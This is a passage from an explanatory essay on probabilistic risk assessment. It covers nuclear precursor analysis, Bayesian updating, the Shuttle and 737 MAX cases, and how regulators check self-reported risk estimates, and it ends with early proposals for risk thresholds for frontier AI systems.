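Analysts have since added tsunamis to their models too. In December 2013, Japan's regulator began requiring operators to carry out a PRA every five years, and the PRAs for restarted pressurised-water reactors include tsunamis. Because analysts revise their models after each accident, the fact that a current PRA covers past accidents is poor evidence that it includes the cause of the next one.

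### Incidents that stopped short of core damage

Lewis and colleagues recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse real incidents with the methods of the *Reactor Safety Study*. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year. A *precursor* is an event that could have been part of a sequence leading to core damage. For each one, analysts take what failed as given and use a plant model to calculate the *conditional core damage probability*, which is the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

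Suppose the invented plant with two generators loses grid power while one generator is out of service for maintenance. The other generator has a 0.02 chance of failing, and people have a 0.1 chance of not restoring power in time, so the conditional core damage probability is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" at 0.001 or above. A similar real event, at the Catawba plant in February 1996, also exceeded that level.

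Analysts can do a similar calculation when equipment was broken but not needed. Suppose that one generator could not start for three months and nobody noticed. The chance of losing grid power in that time is about 0.0075, and the other generator has a 0.03 chance of being unavailable, including for maintenance. The fault raised the probability of core damage by about 2 × 10⁻⁵ above its normal level. The usual threshold for a precursor is an increase of 10⁻⁶.

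Researchers working for the NRC screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, including the Three Mile Island accident. In *Board Notification*, Purple (1982) told the NRC's licensing boards that the researchers estimated the frequency of severe core damage in those years at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. This was 34 to 90 times the frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ implied by the *Reactor Safety Study*. Purple stressed that the estimate was a contractor's assessment of past conditions, not the NRC's position, and that changes the agency had since required should remove about 85% of the risk.

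Later figures were much closer to those in plant models. The NRC calculates an annual index by adding up a year's conditional core damage probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998) gave an average index of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 1992 to 1997. The estimates in the PRAs that operators had recently completed at the NRC's request averaged 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. Travers saw no sign that these estimates were too low, but wrote that the precursor results were "not sufficient to verify" them.

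One reason for his caution is that the index can count the same accident sequence twice. When the grid fails, the index adds the chance that the generators would also have failed, and when the generators fail, it adds the chance that the grid would also have failed. The index also depends on very few events. It was 3 × 10⁻⁵ in 1994 and about 50 times lower in 1997. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme, and attributes about 65% of their total risk to two of them.

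A deeper problem is that the index is only partly an observation. In the grid-failure example, the plant did lose its grid connection and did have a generator out of service, but the 0.02 and the 0.1 came from a model. If the true chance of not restoring power is 0.5 rather than 0.1, the conditional core damage probability and the PRA's frequency for that sequence are both five times too low, so the two could agree and still be wrong. By 2018 the NRC had stopped comparing the index with calculated core damage frequencies, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) notes that such comparisons were "widely deemed to be inappropriate".

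Precursors are more useful for finding gaps in the models. About 15% of those from 1994 to 1996 involved initiating events or conditions that the operators' PRAs did not specifically include. The same was true of three of the five in 1997, including damage to two pumps at the Oconee plant because a tank's water level was too low. Precursors also show how long faults can stay hidden. Between 2008 and 2017 the NRC found 99 precursors that involved degraded equipment or other faulty conditions. In 24 of them the condition had lasted at least ten years, and in 10 it dated from the plant's construction.

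### Updating a calculated frequency

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine a model's result with an accident record. Analysts begin with a *prior distribution*, which describes how likely they think each possible frequency is, and then give more weight to the frequencies that make the observed record more probable. For a constant accident rate, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution. It has a shape parameter a and a second parameter b, measured in reactor-years, and its mean is a/b. After R accidents in T reactor-years, the new mean is:

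(a + R) / (b + T)

Suppose that a PRA gives a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and that analysts choose a shape of 0.5 to express great uncertainty. Then b is 0.5 / (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 10,000 reactor-years, so the prior has the same weight as half an accident in 10,000 reactor-years. A group of similar reactors then operates for 5,000 reactor-years:

| Record | New mean per reactor-year | Chance that the frequency is above 10⁻⁴ |
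|---|---|---|
| Before any operation | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% |
| No accidents | 0.5 / 15,000 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% |
| One accident | 1.5 / 15,000 = 10⁻⁴ | 39% |

One accident doubles the mean, while 5,000 years without one reduce it by only a third, so an accident is much more informative than a clean record of that length. But even after an accident, the analysts would think it more likely than not that the reactors met the benchmark.

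How much one accident changes the estimate depends heavily on how confident the analysts were at the start. If the prior has the same mean but a shape of 5, b is 100,000 reactor-years, and one accident raises the mean only to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. A regulator that lets analysts choose such a confident prior has largely accepted in advance that an accident will not change the result.

Even when a prior is meant to contain little information, the estimate can depend heavily on which one is chosen. Siu and colleagues apply several standard priors of this kind to large early releases, of which American reactors had none in 3,839 reactor-years. Their formulas give a mean frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year with one prior, about 14 times the 9 × 10⁻⁶ they give with another. They advise analysts who need such an estimate for a decision to develop a prior that reflects what people know.

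### Claiming less from the prior

People rarely know enough to justify a complete prior distribution. An engineer might be 90% confident that a program meets its design target but have no opinion about the distribution's exact shape. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed for safety-critical software, takes only the beliefs the engineer is prepared to state and finds the distribution consistent with them that is least favourable to the claim. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) justifies this caution on the grounds that choosing any particular family of distributions is questionable when there is little or no failure data.

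Suppose that engineers want to claim that a reactor's protection software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Their only prior belief is a 90% chance that it fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. The least favourable distribution puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000. After n tests without a failure, the confidence they can justify is approximately:

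0.9e^(−n/100,000) / (0.9e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1e^(−n/10,000))

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 tests. With a prior belief of 50% instead of 90%, they would need about 33,000 tests, slightly more than the 30,000 that the 3/n rule requires.

Under this method, if engineers start out 90% confident only that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, which is the claim being tested, no number of successful tests can guarantee more than 90% confidence in it. The remaining 10% of their belief could lie in failure rates so close above the limit that tests would never distinguish them from rates that meet it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) rejects the complaint that such results are too conservative, because they follow from how little the assessor believes and has observed. It also considers what to do after a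 failed test. Engineers might fix the fault and restart the count, but earlier work by Littlewood and Wright found it more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing.

If many of the tests resemble one another, a program that passes one will probably pass the rest, so 30,000 successes may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tests. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend the conservative method to include doubts about independence. Using the example of a nuclear protection system, they find that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

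These methods let a regulator see which beliefs a claim depends on and ask the engineers to justify them. But they don't reduce the amount of evidence needed to show that a failure rate is very low.

### The Space Shuttle

Few programmes have tested low calculated risks as quickly as the Space Shuttle, because its true risk was so high. Challenger broke up in 1986, on the 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman compared opinions within the programme. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

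If the managers had been right, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about one in a million using the managers' figure and 39% using the engineers'. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure for practical purposes and is compatible with the engineers'.

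Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used a PRA from late in the shuttle programme and 30 years of experience to estimate how the risk had changed over time. They put it at around 1 in 10 per flight in the early years and around 1 in 90 by the end. In a news report carried by the space history website collectSPACE, the programme's manager, John Shannon, said that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time.

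The space shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. By the 3/n rule, that record gives an upper bound as high as 1 in 8 for the risk of loss per flight. If the risk had been 1 in 10, there would have been about an 8% chance of such a record, so NASA would have been fairly lucky, but not extraordinarily so.

Having a PRA did not solve the problem immediately. Some Shuttle PRAs from about a dozen years after the first launch still gave risks many times lower than the retrospective study did, even though analysts already knew about Challenger. The analysts on the retrospective study also knew how Columbia had failed. Their estimates still come from a model, and the 135 flights that informed it cannot independently confirm it.

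### Why airliners are easier to assess than reactors

John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, argues that calculations are not the main reason people can trust airliners. In *Rational Accidents*, he says even the most rigorous assessments can miss errors, because engineering tests and models have inherent limits. By that reasoning, nobody should be able to make airliners as reliable as they are, or know in advance that they will be that reliable. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) explains how the industry does both.

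His answer is that manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown many millions of hours. Investigators study accidents, and manufacturers correct errors that no test had revealed. Regulators can then infer the reliability of a new aircraft mostly from the service record of its predecessors. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and there have been far fewer accidents to learn from, so regulators have to rely on the calculation.

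A single aircraft type can accumulate far more operating experience than a single reactor design. Reactors of every design worldwide had accumulated 15,200 reactor-years by 2013, or about 133 million hours. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft of a single type flies about 100 million hours.

Siu and colleagues' case for PRA answers part of Downer's argument, although they were not replying to him. They agree that whole reactors differ too much for their experience to be pooled. But they consider pooling roughly valid for components, because a pump at one plant is much like a pump at another, and a PRA can combine that experience with the details of a particular plant. Reactor operators also learn from incidents short of an accident. In 2024 they sent the NRC 165 event reports, from which its analysts and inspectors identified most of that year's ten precursors.

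These replies are convincing for individual reactor parts and for the more common failures. They are weaker for the combinations of failures that contribute most to a PRA's total risk estimate, such as an earthquake disabling several systems at once, because component records contain few examples of them. Downer's objection therefore applies most strongly to that total.

His account also implies that regulators can take confidence in a new aircraft design from a good service record only while the design, factory and maintenance stay similar to those that produced the record. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer called this an anomaly with ominous implications, because a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error had endangered the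 flight.

The objection is most serious for new designs. Siu and colleagues report that calculated core damage frequencies for new reactors range from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, well below those of existing plants. Some of the improvement is probably real, because designers have applied the lessons of earlier PRAs. But if the true frequency were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, a hundred such reactors would still most likely run for a century without a core damage accident.

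## What happens when the regulated company supplies the model and its inputs

Companies that design new reactors usually calculate the reactors' core damage frequency themselves. Operators of existing reactors write their own PRAs, and aircraft manufacturers do most of the analysis that compares their designs with the 10⁻⁹ limit. AI developers would probably supply much of the evidence about their own systems too.

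The company supplies the model and its inputs for practical reasons. It has the drawings, test results and maintenance records, and it employs the engineers who know the equipment best. A regulator that built every model itself would have to hire many of the same specialists and would still need the company's data. Modelling also helps the company find weaknesses in its design. But a low risk estimate can save the company a lot of money, and the company chooses many of the assumptions behind that estimate.

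### Three defensible inputs

Suppose core damage at a plant requires a fault, a safeguard failure and an operator mistake. The fault occurs 0.2 times a year, the safeguard fails with probability 0.04, and the operators make the mistake with probability 0.05. The true core damage frequency is 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, four times a limit of 10⁻⁴.

Nobody knows the three inputs exactly, and the evidence is thin enough that an expert could defend any value between half and double the true one. If the company uses half the true value for each, it gets 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.025 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The plant passes comfortably, though nobody has made a false statement. Reducing each input by only 37% would have been enough.

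Analysts with no stake in the answer would seldom get such a result. If they were equally likely to choose half or double the true value for each of the three inputs, only one of the eight possible combinations would pass, the one with all three halved. The others would give between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.2 × 10⁻³. A company can try several combinations and submit the one that passes. It may do this without intending to mislead anyone, because engineers who get a result above the limit have a reason to look for overly cautious assumptions, and less reason to keep looking for optimistic ones once the result is below it.

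A reviewer who tests one input at a time could miss the problem. Correcting any one of the three inputs raises the result to 10⁻⁴, which still just meets the limit. The reviewer would have to correct two together to find that the plant exceeds the limit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS, flight control software that Boeing had added to the new model, to push the nose down repeatedly.

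Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure condition, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA allows a major condition to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. If Boeing had classed such an activation as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would also have applied, and MCAS could activate on one sensor's reading.

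The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would easily recognise the problem, counter it with normal control movements, immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft models.

Boeing also had pilots experience the failure in a simulator. But its engineers reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controls, not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the accident flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

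Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator session in late 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance indicates that pilots should react to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the committee it could find no record of informing the FAA.

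The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work, overseen by an FAA office with 47 staff (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*). By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The agency at first kept the right to review MCAS itself, but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process (Insurance Journal, 2020).

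Gates adds that the safety assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. FAA staff therefore could not easily challenge the judgement that the hazard class depended on. Boeing had also extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, and many of the FAA staff who needed to understand this change did not understand it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel did not object to delegation, which most aviation authorities use, but it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It also noted reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. Boeing had an approved hazard assessment for MCAS even though the system was not safe. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector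 General nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and the FAA's own draft review after the first crash found no violation of its rules.

After the first crash, FAA staff made their own estimate in December 2018 that there would be 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed MCAS, according to The Columbian. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The FAA had already issued instructions to pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

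The FAA expected a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of about 30 years. Spread evenly over that time, 15.4 crashes is about one in every 9,000 years of operation by a single aircraft. About 300 were in service during the 19 weeks between the two crashes, so the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in that period. If the staff had assumed that one pilot in ten would fail to respond correctly, the chance would have been about 12%.

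The figure of 1 in 100 was a judgement, not a measurement. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, recalled asking several of the agency's pilots for such a probability for a different analysis and getting hugely varying answers. He settled on 1 in 100. By December 2018 the FAA was using its own method, but it apparently still did not know about Boeing's 2012 simulator test.

### Reactor operators and the NRC's own models

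The NRC is better placed to question a company's calculation because it has its own PRA for every operating plant, as well as relying on outside peer review of operators' PRAs. Idaho National Laboratory maintains these reference models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, for the NRC. NRC staff use them to analyse precursors and to judge how serious an inspection finding is.

Suppose an operator calculates that a broken pump increased the plant's core damage frequency by 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the SPAR model gives 5 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC generally steps up its inspections when a finding is above 10⁻⁶, so the two results could lead to different levels of inspection. Staff can compare the accident sequences in the two models, find the assumptions that differ and ask the operator to justify its choices. If all three inputs in the earlier example were half the SPAR values, this comparison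 would reveal the pattern, but checking whether each input was defensible would not.

The two models are not fully independent, though. NRC staff rely on the operator for information about plant layout and procedures, and they have used operators' PRAs to check and correct the SPAR models. Both sides also use many of the same methods and industry failure data. The models may therefore agree because they share an error, although a disagreement is still a reason to investigate.

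Calculated risks can come out lower with less checking, as in Japan. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 Japanese reactors with 26 American ones of a similar type and generation. The comparison covered only accidents that begin with faults inside the plant while it is running, and excluded internal flooding where possible. The core damage frequencies calculated for the Japanese reactors were roughly ten times lower on average, and some were as low as those for much newer American designs.

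Part of the difference may be real. Japanese operators installed extra safety equipment after Fukushima, and one of the main additions cuts the calculated frequency by about half. Their data also show lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases about ten times lower. Narukawa and colleagues could not tell how much this contributed, but they concluded that the low totals reflect modelling choices as well as the plants.

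Many of the Japanese figures are now higher than operators reported in 2004, even though the plants have gained equipment since then, which suggests that the earlier figures were too low. American figures have generally fallen since the 1990s. This does not prove that Japanese operators chose assumptions to get low results, or that independent checking explains the higher American figures. But a regulator without its own model would find it hard to tell whether a lower figure came from a safer plant or a more favourable calculation.

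### NASA's limit of 1 in 270

In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX contracts to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The contracts required that the probability of an accident killing or permanently disabling a crew member be no more than 1 in 270. *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* gives this limit for a 210-day mission. By the 3/n rule, confirming from experience that the limit was met would take about 800 missions without such an accident.

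In May 2017 a NASA safety panel found that neither company had yet met the requirement, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*. A NASA official told another committee that the agency expected both companies to meet it or come close, as *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* reports.

The companies and different parts of NASA also had inconsistent views on how to apply the limit, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays*. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in 2018 that without a consistent approach NASA might not clearly record how much risk it was accepting. It recommended that NASA officials decide together, before certification, how to determine that risk. According to the GAO, NASA later documented that Boeing had met the requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX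 in March 2020.

Boeing's Starliner had not yet been to space when NASA recorded that it met the limit. A software timing error kept it from reaching the space station on its first flight, an uncrewed test in December 2019. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station on its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, and NASA later brought it back without them. In February 2026, NASA reclassified the crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that NASA's administrator blamed decision-making and leadership as well as technical flaws. It was unclear when Boeing would next fly astronauts to the station, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*.

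Starliner's flight makes the calculation harder to believe, though it does not prove that the risk was above 1 in 270, since the crew survived. Suppose thruster trouble this serious happens on one flight in three, and one such case in 20 ends with the loss of the crew. That alone would give a risk of 1 in 60. For the spacecraft to meet the limit, no more than one case in 90 could end that way. Three flights are too few to estimate either rate well.

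SpaceX has carried astronauts since 2020 without losing a crew, but that record can't confirm the limit either. Twenty flights without a loss would give an upper bound of about 1 in 7. Both companies had passed the same test on paper, so the results didn't show that one spacecraft would have so much more trouble than the other. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Boeing misstated the risk. The company and NASA may have been wrong about parts of a system that had never flown.

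### Banks that estimate their own risks

Banking provides better evidence of how companies behave when their own estimates determine what a regulator requires, because borrowers default far more often than reactors melt down. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and can absorb losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank with an approved internal model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules converts that estimate into a capital requirement. The capital is meant to cover a year's unexpected losses with 99.9% probability.

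Nobody can check that 99.9% by observation, because losses should exceed the capital in only one year in 1,000, and confirming this would take about 3,000 years without such a loss. Supervisors can check the estimated default probabilities. If a bank has 10,000 loans with an estimated default probability of 0.5%, it should see about 50 defaults a year. A hundred defaults would suggest that the estimate is too low, although a recession could also cause them.

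Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), used German data on individual loans to study how banks responded. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so some loans were under internal models while others were still under the standard approach, in which a bank's own estimates do not affect its capital requirement. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups in the same economic conditions, and even compare loans to the same firm.

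The study found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the internal models had higher default and loss rates than loans under the standard approach, but lower capital requirements. The banks also charged higher interest where they had underestimated the risk more, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than reported. Underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest mistakes would not easily explain.

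In 2017 the international committee that writes the Basel rules adopted an *output floor*. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure to which its capital requirement applies, can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard approach. The table shows the effect for a bank whose loans are all to companies without a credit rating. It assumes that the bank loses 45% of a loan if the borrower defaults, that the loans last 2.5 years, and that the basic capital requirement is 8%:

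| Bank's estimate of yearly default probability | Capital from the formula | Capital with the output floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4% of the loan | 7.4% |
| 0.5% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.25% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

If the true probability is 1%, the bank still saves capital by reporting 0.5%, but it gains nothing more by reporting 0.25%. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates but does not remove the incentive to make them. It can also penalise a bank whose loans really are very safe. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025 and plans to reach the full 72.5% in 2030, so there is little evidence yet of its effect on banks' estimates.

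### Matching the check to the problem

A company's risk estimate can be too low because the company made an honest mistake, chose favourable assumptions or concealed something. The Boeing 737 MAX is a fairly clear case of alleged concealment. Boeing discovered that a warning meant to alert pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, wrote that the company kept building aircraft with the fault and hid it from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year.

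| Problem | Example | Checks likely to find it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Simulator tests that leave out other alarms | Operating experience; reviewers with different expertise | Penalties for false statements |
| Selective assumption | Three inputs, each at half its true value | A reference model; comparing many estimates with outcomes | Checking whether each input is defensible |
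| Concealment | A fault the company knows about and does not report | Access to original records; whistleblowers | A review of the documents the company submits |

A regulator can't always tell whether a company hid information or misjudged its importance. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the 2012 simulator test, perhaps to conceal it, or perhaps because its engineers sincerely thought it unimportant.

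A reference model built by the regulator is the best check on selective assumptions, because the company does not control its inputs. Such models are expensive, and the regulator's staff must understand the system well enough to build one. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first 737 MAX crash, so they could hardly have modelled it properly during certification.

**Prescribed inputs** leave the company with fewer choices. In the three-input example, if the regulator sets one input at its true value and the company halves the other two, the result is 10⁻⁴, exactly at the limit. If the regulator sets two and the company halves the third, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the plant exceeds the limit. The Basel rules restrict banks' choices partly by fixing the formula and setting a minimum default probability. But a prescribed value may be wrong for a particular design, and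 a company that can't use its own data has less reason to collect any.

Regulators outside banking can also apply a **floor** to a calculated risk, as Britain does by limiting reliability claims for nuclear software. A floor does not require the regulator to judge the company's honesty, and it is most useful where evidence for a lower figure would be hard to check.

Access to raw data is the most direct protection against concealment. House investigators learned of the slow simulator response from Boeing's internal records, after receiving about 600,000 pages from the company, the FAA, airlines and others. Such records can contain decisive evidence, but the investigators already knew which system had failed. A regulator reading the same records before a crash would have had to recognise that one simulator test was important.

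Outside peer review can find mistakes and weak arguments, but only if reviewers see the analysis. After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of the FAA's method for estimating accident risk. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that analysts sometimes varied their inputs one at a time but did not fully account for several uncertainties acting together. The same weakness would let the three-input plant pass. The reviewers also recommended independent peer review of the FAA's analyses after significant incidents, according to The Columbian. The FAA refused to discuss its December 2018 estimate with them. In the nuclear industry, many peer reviewers work for other operators or for consultants, so they know the subject well but may share the habits and assumptions of the analysts they review.

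Penalties can deter false statements, but someone has to discover the statements and prove they were false. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted one of the company's former pilots of fraud the following year. Penalties are even less useful against a company that halves three uncertain inputs, because it can defend each figure.

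Regulators can also take decisions back from the company. HSToday reports that when the FAA assessed the changes that would let the MAX fly again, it did not delegate the compliance findings on those changes to Boeing. This gave the FAA more control, but the agency was checking a few changes to one aircraft at a time of intense public attention. Doing the same for every new design would take far more staff.

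### A target below the company's own figure

The regulator could also change the target so that the company gains less from calculating a low frequency. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, suggest this because Japanese reactors already report frequencies far below 10⁻⁴. They fear that if the regulator demanded 10⁻⁶ instead, utilities would adjust their PRAs, consciously or not, until they got that number. They call this the "curse of 10⁻⁶".

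Under the proposal, the government would set upper limits on harm to the public and on large radioactive releases. Each utility would then propose targets for its own plants that are lower than its current calculated results, including one for core damage frequency. For example, a utility whose plant has a calculated frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ might propose a target of 10⁻⁵, so it would have to keep improving even though it already met the international benchmark.

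The utility could still try to reach its target by changing the model instead of the plant. Zheng and colleagues propose several safeguards against this. The utility would have to recalculate its baseline at a safety review every ten years, using current data and methods, and set a new target below it. It would also have to commit to real improvements in equipment, procedures or emergency measures. The regulator would examine the PRA and its supporting data, and the utility would keep updating the model with operating experience.

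Suppose better failure data alone reduced the calculated frequency from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. At the next review, 2 × 10⁻⁵ would become the new baseline, and the utility would need physical or procedural changes to reduce it further. The regulator could also compare the same model's results with and without a proposed improvement, so that many of the model's errors cancel out.

These safeguards mainly address optimistic modelling, but a utility could also benefit from overstating its baseline. If its best estimate were 5 × 10⁻⁶, it could use cautious assumptions to report 10⁻⁵ and then promise 7 × 10⁻⁶, a target that even a small improvement might meet. The utility would still have to make real changes, but the regulator would have to judge whether they were enough.

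The proposal therefore depends on a regulator that can examine the models closely. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Japan's regulator gives general comments on utilities' PRAs without rigorously verifying them, and that the country has few PRA specialists. The upper limits on public harm would also still require a calculated total, so a utility close to a limit would have the same reason as before to underestimate that total.

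## Calculating the probability of catastrophe from an AI system

Nuclear regulators have a core damage benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and fifty years of practice in calculating core damage frequencies to compare with it. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate the risk from an AI system, most of them since 2025, but the laws and company policies that might use these calculations seldom set a maximum acceptable risk.

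### Proposed limits and current law

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits that could trigger extra safety measures for the most advanced AI systems. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a system. A capability threshold is based on what the system can do, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be, which makes it a probabilistic safety goal. The paper's example would forbid an increase of more than Y percentage points in the chance that cybercriminals use a system to do X dollars of damage, with X and Y left unspecified.

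They prefer risk thresholds in principle because these deal with harm directly. A limit in expected deaths or dollars can apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a company that has set its limit in advance can't easily decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But they consider current risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as German banks did. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company would estimate the level of capability at which the risk would become too high, then test its systems for that capability.

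Copying a figure from another industry would not work well. An AI catastrophe could endanger everyone, and if Britain's upper level of 10⁻⁴ per year for people near a nuclear site applied to eight billion people, it would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year. The Dutch limit would be too strict to check. For an accident that kills a million people, it would be 10⁻¹⁵ per year, far below the chance of a flaw in any analysis.

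*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' own published thresholds for cyberattacks generally contain no probabilities. Many rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Some do contain other numbers. The developer Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's 2023 draft referred to a doubling of an attacker's productivity, but the company later removed this.

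Many companies also compare a new system with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that this could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each new system were allowed to add 25% to the risk from the previous one, ten releases would multiply the risk by about nine.

The law is no more specific. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds don't limit how probable such an event may be. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Measure 3.3 of the Act's Code of Practice, companies that sign agree to model these risks with "state of the art" methods. The code doesn't define the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk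 Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, finds no consensus on what it means. Two companies could therefore follow the code with methods that give very different numbers.

### Hazards, pathways and bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents the method closest to a reactor PRA. Assessors work through a fixed list of a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each item could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Using a fixed list makes them less likely to examine only the dangers people already discuss.

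Wisakanto and colleagues do not think anyone can justify precise probabilities for new and rare events, so assessors choose broad bands, such as "between 1% and 10%". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula for combining them:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose assessors put the first probability between 10% and 100%, and the other two between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the three gives a result between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The ranges show how uncertain the assessors are, but a regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could not tell whether the system met it.

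### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, aim for a more detailed calculation. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity, their categories allow 560 combinations, many of them unrealistic.
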